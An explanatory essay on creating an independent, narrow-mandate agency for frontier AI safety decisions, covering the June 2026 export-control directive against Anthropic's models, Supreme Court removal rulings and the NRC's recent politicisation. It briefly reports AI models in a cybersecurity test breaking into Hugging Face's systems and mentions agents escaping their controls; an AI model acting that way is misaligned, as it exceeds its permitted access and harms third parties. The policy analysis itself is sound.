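# Independent agencies with narrow mandates for frontier AI safety decisions

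## What a frontier AI safety decision is, and who takes it now

An independent agency with a narrow mandate is a public body that a legislature gives one main task and shields from political direction of its individual decisions. The best-known examples are central banks, which set interest rates to keep prices stable. Since 2023, some legislators and policy researchers have wanted a similar body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. It would take over decisions that now belong mostly to frontier developers (the companies that train those models) and occasionally to politicians.

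Because the frontier moves, lawmakers have had to choose how to define a frontier model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses "systemic risk" by default once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26. The US federal government goes by a model's capabilities instead. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to designate "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can count the operations they use in training, but they learn how a model did on the classified test only if officials choose to share the result.

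### The decisions at stake

A safety decision is a binding choice about whether a model may be trained, used inside the company, released or kept running, and under what conditions.

Decisions about training come first, and they are difficult because nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. Decisions about internal use come next, since developers use new models in their own research and tests well before customers see them. Harm can start at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* covers this incident and others like it.

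Developers can attach conditions to a model's release, so the decision is seldom a plain yes or no. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released one underlying model as two products (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

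The last decision is to stop a training run or withdraw a model already in use. Withdrawal disrupts customers who have built their work on the model. It also works only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Once the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep running a copy.

All of these decisions depend on how much risk is acceptable, and somebody has to settle that before any single case can have a right answer. Car regulation treats setting the standard and deciding the case as separate jobs. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency can also order a recall when a particular car has a defect. Setting the standard is largely a value judgment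 about how much safety is worth how much cost, while deciding the case is largely a matter of fact. A standard written beforehand also restrains whoever decides the case, because the company can ask where it failed to meet the standard. An official with no standard to apply has to make both judgments at once, about a named company and usually in a hurry.

### Delegation

Legislators do not test AI models and could not do it well, but they can delegate by passing a law that gives another body the power to decide, with conditions attached. Economists call the legislature the principal and the body that acts for it the agent, just as they would a homeowner and the builder she hires.

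The agent usually knows more than the principal, which is why the principal hires it and also why it is hard to check. Its aims may also differ from the principal's. An official who fears being blamed for a disaster may refuse too many models, another who hopes for a later job in the industry may refuse too few, and a third may mostly want to please the president who appointed them. Legislatures respond by writing down an objective, requiring reports, controlling the budget and keeping some power to dismiss officials. Tighter control makes it harder for the agent to pursue its own ends, but too much leaves legislatures making decisions they are badly placed to make. Frontier AI adds a second knowledge gap, because the developer knows its model far better than any agency does.

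A legislature that passes no law on frontier AI safety leaves the decisions to the developer, whose interest in safety competes with its need for revenue and its fear of rivals.

### Who decides as of December 2026

In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their controls. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies advise companies to assess the risks before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to start or resume only when their own leadership is satisfied. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates the companies' role when it describes safety claims as resting "entirely" on evaluations that companies produce or commission. The US and British governments also test some models, though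 neither can insist on doing so.

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. The administration renamed it in the autumn of 2026, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as evaluations under voluntary agreements and help with voluntary standards, which do not include blocking a release. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year. In November it had no permanent head, and former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

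The June executive order created a second voluntary channel for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before trusted partners receive it. Officials finished the detailed framework in August. By September 10 they had not published it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget but no more power to compel developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill for access. In September the institute wrote that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The next month, a minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models again (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

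The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a much firmer legal basis. The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, impose fines and, where necessary, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state makes developers wait for permission.

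### The directive of June 12, 2026

In June 2026 the US government nevertheless took two frontier models off the market within a day of receiving a complaint.

Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with US officials before releasing the model on June 9, and the company says the government explicitly approved the launch, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next 24 hours. At least five other companies also called. On Friday officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take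 both models down and would not describe the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

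Lutnick relied on export control law for his authority. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department inform a company, by private letter, that it needs a license because its goods might reach foreign military intelligence. Both uses were a stretch. The department had advised since 2009 that remote access to software on someone else's servers is not an export, and a bill to give it power over such access was still pending in Congress. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that letters of this kind are routine for chip shipments to particular Chinese buyers, but nobody had used one against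 all foreigners. To recall a product, Lutnick used a power that Congress had delegated eight years earlier with exports in mind.

The stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported this in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

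The two sides have never agreed on what happened that Friday. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. Most of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

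The published evidence on the technical question favors Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in that finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response looked "way out of line" with the report's contents. The government has published no analysis that contradicts her.

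On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He said the department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The word "approve" is striking because the executive order of June 2 had created a voluntary scheme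 and stated that it authorized no mandatory licensing.

No court ruled on whether Lutnick had the authority. A customer with staff in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler insisted that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." That may be true, since officials had tested Fable before its release, but the letter came less than a day after Amazon's call.

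Nobody could point, then or afterwards, to a published standard that Fable 5 had failed. An unnamed official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. That is a standard of a sort, but it was not available to developers on June 9. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, for how many tasks, and how easy they are to find and use. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so for now the industry is writing the criteria. The decision did have the advantage of speed. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, a procedure with notice and hearings might have left it open for weeks.

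### The proposal

Anthropic objected to the procedure. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." A cabinet secretary could run such a process. An independent agency with a narrow mandate would also change who decides. Specialists would make the decisions, and neither a president nor a congressional majority could steer them in individual cases. Their task would be safety, and others would handle trade, industrial policy and past disputes.

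In American politics, the idea goes back at least to September 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would have to register with an "independent oversight body" and obtain a license. To keep the license, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture, in which firms steer their regulator towards their own interests.

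Blumenthal and Hawley's one-page framework did not settle who would appoint the members of the body it proposed, on what grounds a president could remove them, or how much risk a licensed model could carry. Congress did not enact it. When the two senators introduced a bill on testing advanced models in 2025, they gave the job to the Department of Energy, under a cabinet secretary. None of the newer frontier AI bills had become law by December 2026 either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sponsor of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, was still rewriting it in November. By then the Supreme Court had taken up, in Trump v. Slaughter, how far Congress may protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal.

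## Independence: from whom, and by what means

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress generally may not stop the president from dismissing the heads of federal agencies that enforce the law against private parties. Removal protection is only one part of independence, though, and people other than the president also pressure agencies.

An agency that made safety decisions about frontier AI could be independent of the legislature that created it, the president or ministers who run the government, or the developers it regulates. The law could protect it well from one of these and leave it exposed to pressure from another.

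### Independent of whom

Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 with directors who answered only to private stockholders. According to the history in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Alexander Hamilton wanted this arrangement because he feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit. The bank was therefore independent of Congress and the president but dependent on the investors who owned it. President Andrew Jackson objected to this kind of dependence in 1832, when he vetoed a new charter for the successor bank and complained that it made the rich richer.

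William Humphrey's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) led to the main precedent on removal protection. By statute, the president could dismiss him only for a stated cause, but his independence from industry was doubtful. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his concurrence in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Humphrey joined the commission in 1925 after a failed run for the Senate and had close ties to lumber companies in the Northwest, an industry the FTC had recently investigated.

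Limits on the president's control of an agency also tend to shift power to Congress, which still holds hearings, confirms appointees and writes budgets. Elena Kagan made this point in a 2001 law review article, before she became a justice. The majority in Slaughter quoted it to support a ruling from which she dissented.

### The channels of control

Politicians can steer an agency by choosing who sits on it. At the FTC, the president nominates five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The choice of chair matters most, since the chair usually directs the staff and sets the agenda. The president now picks the FTC's chair from among the commissioners, who used to elect the chair themselves.

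Long, staggered terms mean that a new president inherits earlier presidents' appointees. FTC commissioners serve seven years, and governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14. But a long term gives little independence without protection from removal. The Supreme Court said in a footnote to Cook that when an official can be dismissed at will, the term's expiry date limits how long they can serve but doesn't guarantee that they will serve that long.

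Removal protection usually limits dismissal to a short list of grounds, such as inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. Most of its effect is on officials who are never dismissed. Without it, an official who knows that any past mistake could serve as a pretext for removal will consider that before voting, which is why the Court called unconstrained removal corrosive even for governors who keep their jobs.

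A legislature can also influence an agency through its budget, though more slowly. If it dislikes the agency's decisions, it can leave every statutory power in place and cut the staff who would use them. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has to request its budget from Congress. Its request for fiscal 2027 was $892.3 million, about 8 percent below the previous year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026).

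The White House can also review rules before an agency issues them. For decades presidents reviewed the major rules of ordinary departments this way but exempted independent agencies. President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which told independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House unit that reviews them. The order exempted only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy from review. It also barred agency staff from taking legal positions that contradict the president or the attorney general. At a Senate hearing that September, lawmakers worried that review of the NRC's actions would allow backroom influence, according to Energy Central's *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*. Review matters a great deal for a safety body because a president who can use it to soften the safety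 standard has little need to interfere in individual cases.

The crudest way for a minister to influence an agency is to instruct it on individual cases, and most people who call an agency independent mean that it is free from such instructions. A minister who can tell a regulator to approve a particular product controls the regulator, even if it is formally independent.

Finally, Congress can abolish an agency, split it up or move its powers elsewhere, and no ordinary statute can prevent a later one from doing so. An American AI safety agency would have no protection comparable to that of the European Central Bank, which is more secure than almost any other body because its independence is in the EU treaties, and amending those requires every member government to agree.

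Politicians can influence a regulator through all of these channels. Developers have other means, chiefly their control of information and the jobs they can offer the regulator's staff. A 14-year term does not reduce their control of information.

### Scoring independence

Economists and political scientists turn the channels into numbers by reading statutes. The standard index for central banks comes from Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, who published it in 1992. They scored 16 legal provisions from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence), sorted them into four groups and took a weighted average:

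Score = 0.20 × governor + 0.15 × policy + 0.15 × objectives + 0.50 × lending limits

The first group covers the governor's appointment, term and dismissal. A term of more than eight years scores 1 and a term under four years scores 0. The second group covers who has final authority over monetary policy, the third covers the goals the law sets, and the fourth covers limits on the bank's lending to the government.

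These weights suit central banks. Half of the score depends on lending to the government, which drives inflation and has no obvious counterpart in AI safety. A bank also scores higher if price stability is its main or only goal, so a narrow mandate itself raises the independence score. To test whether narrow mandates and independence have separate effects, researchers have to remove the part of the score based on goals.

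Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the method to regulators of other industries in 2002. He used five equally weighted groups of questions: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organization, and its regulatory powers. One question, for example, is who besides a court can overturn the agency's decisions. His version is closer to what a frontier AI agency would need. But it too measures only independence from politicians, so a regulator that depended completely on the firms it regulates could score very well.

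Scores like these measure formal independence, which is what the law grants. Actual independence, or how freely the body decides in practice, can be quite different, so Cukierman and his colleagues also counted how often central bank governors lost their jobs. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but governors customarily offered to resign when the government or even the finance minister changed, and between 1950 and 1989 the bank went through nearly one governor a year. Martino Maggetti compared 16 European regulators in 2007 and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Older agencies and those with strong ties to their foreign counterparts tended to be freer in practice than the law provided.

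A score based on statutory text can also miss changes that judges make to the law. The NRC's removal clause has the same wording in December 2026 as in January 2025, so a coder working from the statute would give it the same score.

### The rulings of June 29, 2026

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal in the statute. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision that upheld the same clause.

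Six justices ruled against her and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts began from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that officers who carry out the laws are using the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. He read the First Congress's debates of 1789 as settling the point. He also argued that if officials answer to the president and the president answers to voters, voters know whom to blame.

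The 1935 Court had avoided this by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial." Roberts replied that an agency that writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies is executing the law, even if its work is labeled "quasi."

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Constitution does not mention removal, and in her view this leaves the matter to Congress and the president, who have been creating commissions with removal protection for about 140 years. She also adopted a practical argument from the 1935 opinion, that an official cannot be counted on to resist someone who can dismiss them at any moment. If she is right, an agency whose heads serve at will has no independence from the president, even if it keeps its five members and fixed terms.

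On the same day, five justices let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, found that the law entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that a social media post calling on her to resign provided neither. He did not fully define "cause" but set a fairly high standard for it. The misconduct has to be serious, and its connection to the official's duties matters.

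Cook's lawsuit continues, and Trump may try again with proper notice. Roberts' explanation of why the Federal Reserve may have removal protection matters most for other agencies. He reasoned that the founding generation set up the First and Second Banks outside presidential control because it feared political manipulation of money, and that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition. The government had not contested the point. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between this reasoning and Slaughter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in Cook, asked in her Slaughter dissent why the founders' worry about political interference should count only when the subject is money. Roberts' answer was that no similar tradition exists for the FTC. An agency whose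 subject is new cannot rely on that historical reasoning, however good the practical case for protecting it.

The Court did not rule on specialized courts such as the Tax Court, or on "inferior officers," the officials who work under an agency's head. It did not mention the civil service. The ruling might give the president more authority to remove federal workers, according to a comment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although other precedents protect them. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to challenge the affected agencies' past decisions by arguing that the agencies' statutes were flawed from the beginning.

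### Could an AI safety body fit the exception?

The leaders of a body that licensed frontier models almost certainly could not be protected from removal by the president. The body would write rules for private companies, decide whether a given model met them and penalize developers that ignored its orders. Roberts called these powers executive in the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court might look for founding-era analogues when it considers other agencies. The founding era had a national bank, chartered in 1791, but no body that licensed dangerous general-purpose technology.

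Congress probably cannot protect frontier AI safety decisions by giving them to the Federal Reserve, whose governors already have protection from removal. In a footnote to Cook, Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy."

Congress has more room to create an independent body that only investigates and reports. In Slaughter the Supreme Court said that Congress may still set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and pointed to an older distinction between enforcing the law and gathering information for legislators. Congress could probably create an office that tested frontier models and published the results, with a head the president could not dismiss. But the office could not block a release, and even forcing a developer to hand over a model might count as executing the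 law against a private party.

Another option is for a cabinet department to refuse or withdraw permission for a model, with developers able to appeal to a tribunal whose judges have protected terms. Such a tribunal could have made Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick produce evidence for the June directive against Anthropic's models. But the Court did not decide the question of specialized courts. A tribunal also cannot act until somebody brings it a case, so although it would protect developers from hasty government decisions, it would do nothing if the government never examined a model.

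Congress also keeps some tools that do not involve removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes, which on a commission split between the parties would require a member of the minority to agree. It warns that such rules can slow an agency down or stop it altogether. A president who can fire members at will can also stop the agency by dismissing enough of them. The effect of a stoppage depends on the law's default. If developers may release a model unless the agency objects, a paralyzed agency leaves them free to do so. If they need permission first, paralysis blocks every release, and the whole industry complains to the president. Requiring permission therefore gives a president a reason to keep the agency working, but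 also a reason to fill it with people who will approve releases.

Congress could still write removal protection into the statute and hope that a different Court would uphold it. This is risky because in earlier cases the Court struck out the unlawful removal clause and left the rest of the statute standing. If it did so again, the president would control a powerful agency that Congress had meant to be independent. Congress could guard against this by providing that the agency's powers lapse if its removal protection is struck down, but such a ruling would then immediately leave the country without a safety regulator.

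Gorsuch raised the same problem for the agencies that already exist. Congress gave them broad powers on the understanding that no president would fully control them, and now presidents do. Congress can grant such powers by a bare majority, but taking them back requires a new law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

Many people who want an independent AI agency mainly want to keep legislators out of its decisions, and they would give it its own income, broad powers and few reporting duties. In the United States, each of those features now strengthens the White House. Control of the budget is one of the few checks Congress has left on an agency whose head the president can dismiss. If an AI agency had its own fees and an at-will director, no congressional majority could control it, and it would answer only to the president.

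### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The NRC is the closest American counterpart to the proposed body, an expert commission that decides whether a dangerous technology is safe enough to run. The president also exerted control over it a year before Slaughter.

On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a "wholesale revision" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations and set deadlines for its licensing decisions. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported that the email firing Hanson gave no reason, and that a White House spokeswoman later said organizations do better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction." Hanson was the first commissioner any president had fired since the NRC began in 1975, according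 to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Republican senators argued that Trump had the authority to fire Hanson and a reason to do it, alleging that Hanson had deliberately slowed reactor approvals (E&E News' *NRC nominee vows to promote safety, independence*). The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more nuclear power, objected that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors.

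By September the commission was down to three members. At a Senate hearing that month, its two Democrats said Trump might fire them if they got in the way of faster approvals. Matthew Marzano said he might be fired for refusing an unsafe design, but insisted that the NRC would refuse it anyway (Washington Examiner, *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans*). The chair, David Wright, confirmed that an administration official had told the agency it would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had approved (E&E News, *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*). Wright said he had rejected the idea.

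The commissioners described pressure but denied that it would change a licensing decision. One would expect them to say roughly this in public whether or not it was true. Senators could not observe how a commissioner would vote on an unsafe reactor that the White House wanted, but they could observe the rules, which have changed a lot.

In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. One proposal would drop the principle that nuclear operators must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," even where it is already under the legal limit. Ho Nieh, who took Hanson's seat and became chair, defends the change in Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026). He compares the principle to a rule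 that everyone must drive as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit of 55. He says the change would remove only the vagueness and leave the limits as they are.

The analogy is fair in that an open-ended duty is hard to comply with. But a duty to go below the limit where that costs little does reduce exposure, so removing it can lower actual precaution even if every limit stays the same. The Democrats' letter adds that the proposal would, in some circumstances, let operators apply for higher limits on public exposure.

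In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress made permanent in 1957. The order had told the commission to cut the panel to the legal minimum. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that under the new rule the commission no longer has to send the panel applications for license renewal, and the panel loses its right to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections. Nieh says it directs scarce expertise to novel designs, and the panel's own chair supports it. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to keep an AI testing body independent by making it purely advisory, because the NRC was able to consult its experts less without firing them.

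The NRC's staff has also shrunk. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving are the most experienced; the 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more positions (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

It is hard to say how much of this is the president's doing. Congress had also asked the NRC for faster licensing, with support from both parties, and some of the old rules were written for reactor types that few companies now want to build. Nieh maintains that the commission remains autonomous, a view that the headline of an article by Acharya (2026) sums up as "Independence does not mean isolation." An agency can hardly ignore a national demand for electricity. Still, the White House chose the subjects and deadlines and created one of the vacancies, all while the NRC's removal clause was formally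 in force.

### The European and British bodies

The EU AI Office has powers over developers but hardly exists in law as a separate body. It is part of a European Commission department, and the AI Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission. The office's director is a Commission official without a protected term like a Federal Reserve governor's. By contrast, the Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias.

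The Commission as a whole is well insulated from national governments. The EU treaties forbid its members to take instructions from them, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a body, by a two-thirds vote. So neither the French government nor a majority in the Bundestag can order the AI Office to spare a local developer. But the Commission's own leadership can, and it also runs the EU's industrial policy and its trade talks with Washington. A fine on an American developer affects both. The office is therefore not insulated from the considerations that a narrow mandate would exclude.

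The UK AI Security Institute has no formal independence. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no statute sets out its tasks, and its staff work for ministers. In February 2025 the technology secretary changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and announced in a speech that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. These changes needed no legislation, whereas changing an independent agency's mandate would have required an act of Parliament.

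The institute would score close to zero on either kind of index. But it has built a reputation for technical work that developers take seriously, and suppressing its findings would hurt ministers politically. It therefore has some independence in practice, though none formally. However, a reputation is easier to keep when no binding decision depends on it, and the institute has never had to refuse permission for a model that a prime minister wanted launched.

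### Was removal protection ever worth much?

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman argues that commissioners always faced risks for defying a president and rewards for falling in line, whatever their statute said, and that these incentives swayed agencies long before anyone was fired. He would insulate the measurement of AI systems rather than the political decisions, and have private verifiers do the testing. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verifiers, so the ruling suits his agenda, but his history is sound. Gorsuch likewise says that politicians kept control of FTC appointments and had many other ways to influence the agency's decisions. Good Authority points out that even the Federal Reserve is not safe, since a president has other ways to press for lower interest rates, and it remains unsettled whether he can fire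 the heads of its regional banks.

Removal protection does give officials some independence, even if that independence is "partly an illusion." Cook has kept her seat since August 2025 because a court could hold the president to the word "cause." Slaughter lost hers even though her removal clause was more detailed, but her agency had no founding-era bank as a precedent. At the NRC, no president had fired a commissioner in half a century, and three months after the first dismissal, two commissioners told the Senate that they could be fired too. Removal protection never made officials neutral, and it did not keep Humphrey away from the lumber companies, but it made defying the president less risky for them. The administration fought two cases up to the Supreme Court to end that protection, which is hard to explain if it had no effect.

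## A narrow mandate: what it includes and leaves out

Protection from dismissal makes it safer for officials to defy a president, but it doesn't help them decide when to do so. They need a mandate, a legal duty to pursue certain ends, to guide that decision. Supporters of an AI safety agency usually want its mandate to be narrow, though they don't all mean the same thing by "narrow".

A legislature can narrow an agency's mandate by limiting its objectives, the considerations it may weigh, or its powers. An agency can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another. The Bank of England's rate-setters have one main objective, low inflation, but they may consider anything that affects prices, from oil shipments to wage deals. Australia's Gene Technology Regulator has the considerable power to refuse a license for a genetically modified crop, but it may not consider whether the crop would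 help or hurt farm exports. CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, has almost no powers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American industry, so its superiors care about more than safety.

### The case for a single objective

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out mathematically why it is risky to give one person several jobs. In their model, an agent divides effort among tasks, written as a list t, at a personal cost C(t). The employer can't see the effort, only noisy signals of it, and pays a wage that rises with each signal at a chosen rate. If α is the list of those rates and μ(t) is what the signals show on average, the agent picks the effort that maximizes

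αᵀμ(t) − C(t)

The employer knows this and sets the rates to maximize

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

B(t) is the benefit of the work to the employer, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and Σ describes how noisy the signals are. The last term is the cost of making the agent's pay depend partly on luck. This cost grows with the noise, so strong rewards for a badly measured task are expensive.

Now suppose that how tired the agent gets depends only on total effort, however it is divided. A higher reward for one task then pulls effort away from the others. If the employer can't measure the others, the only way to protect them is to reward the measurable task less, and sometimes the best wage is flat. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a school that pays teachers by their students' test scores, which may lead teachers to drill basic skills more and encourage curiosity less. They mention a teacher in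 South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to improve her rating.

Regulators aren't paid for each reactor they approve, so the model doesn't apply directly. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) replaces the wage with reputation, so officials work hard because they want outsiders to think well of them. In this model too, incentives weaken when an agency has several missions. They weaken further when the missions are "fuzzy," meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing. If a regulator approves a reactor quickly, an outsider who doesn't know whether it was trying to be fast or careful can't tell whether it did well. The paper also predicts that agencies with several missions will get less autonomy, so a legislature that wants an independent agency has a reason to give it one mission.

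Giving a safety agency a second job is a problem because the second job is usually easier to measure. The agency can count the licenses it issues and the days each one takes, but not the accidents its refusals prevent. For this kind of problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and restrict outside activities most tightly when the main work is hard to measure. An agency responsible for both AI safety and American leadership in AI would see a success in leadership every time a company launched a model, but would never see its successes in safety. This is a stronger reason to give the agency no role in promoting AI than a general preference for tidy organization, though it rests on economic models and not on a test of real agencies.

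### Reactors, airlines and modified crops

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC tried to protect the public without holding back a new industry, and during the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. President Gerald Ford signed the split into law that October (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The new NRC took over regulation of civilian nuclear power. Promotion and nuclear weapons production went to a body that became part of the Department of Energy, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*.

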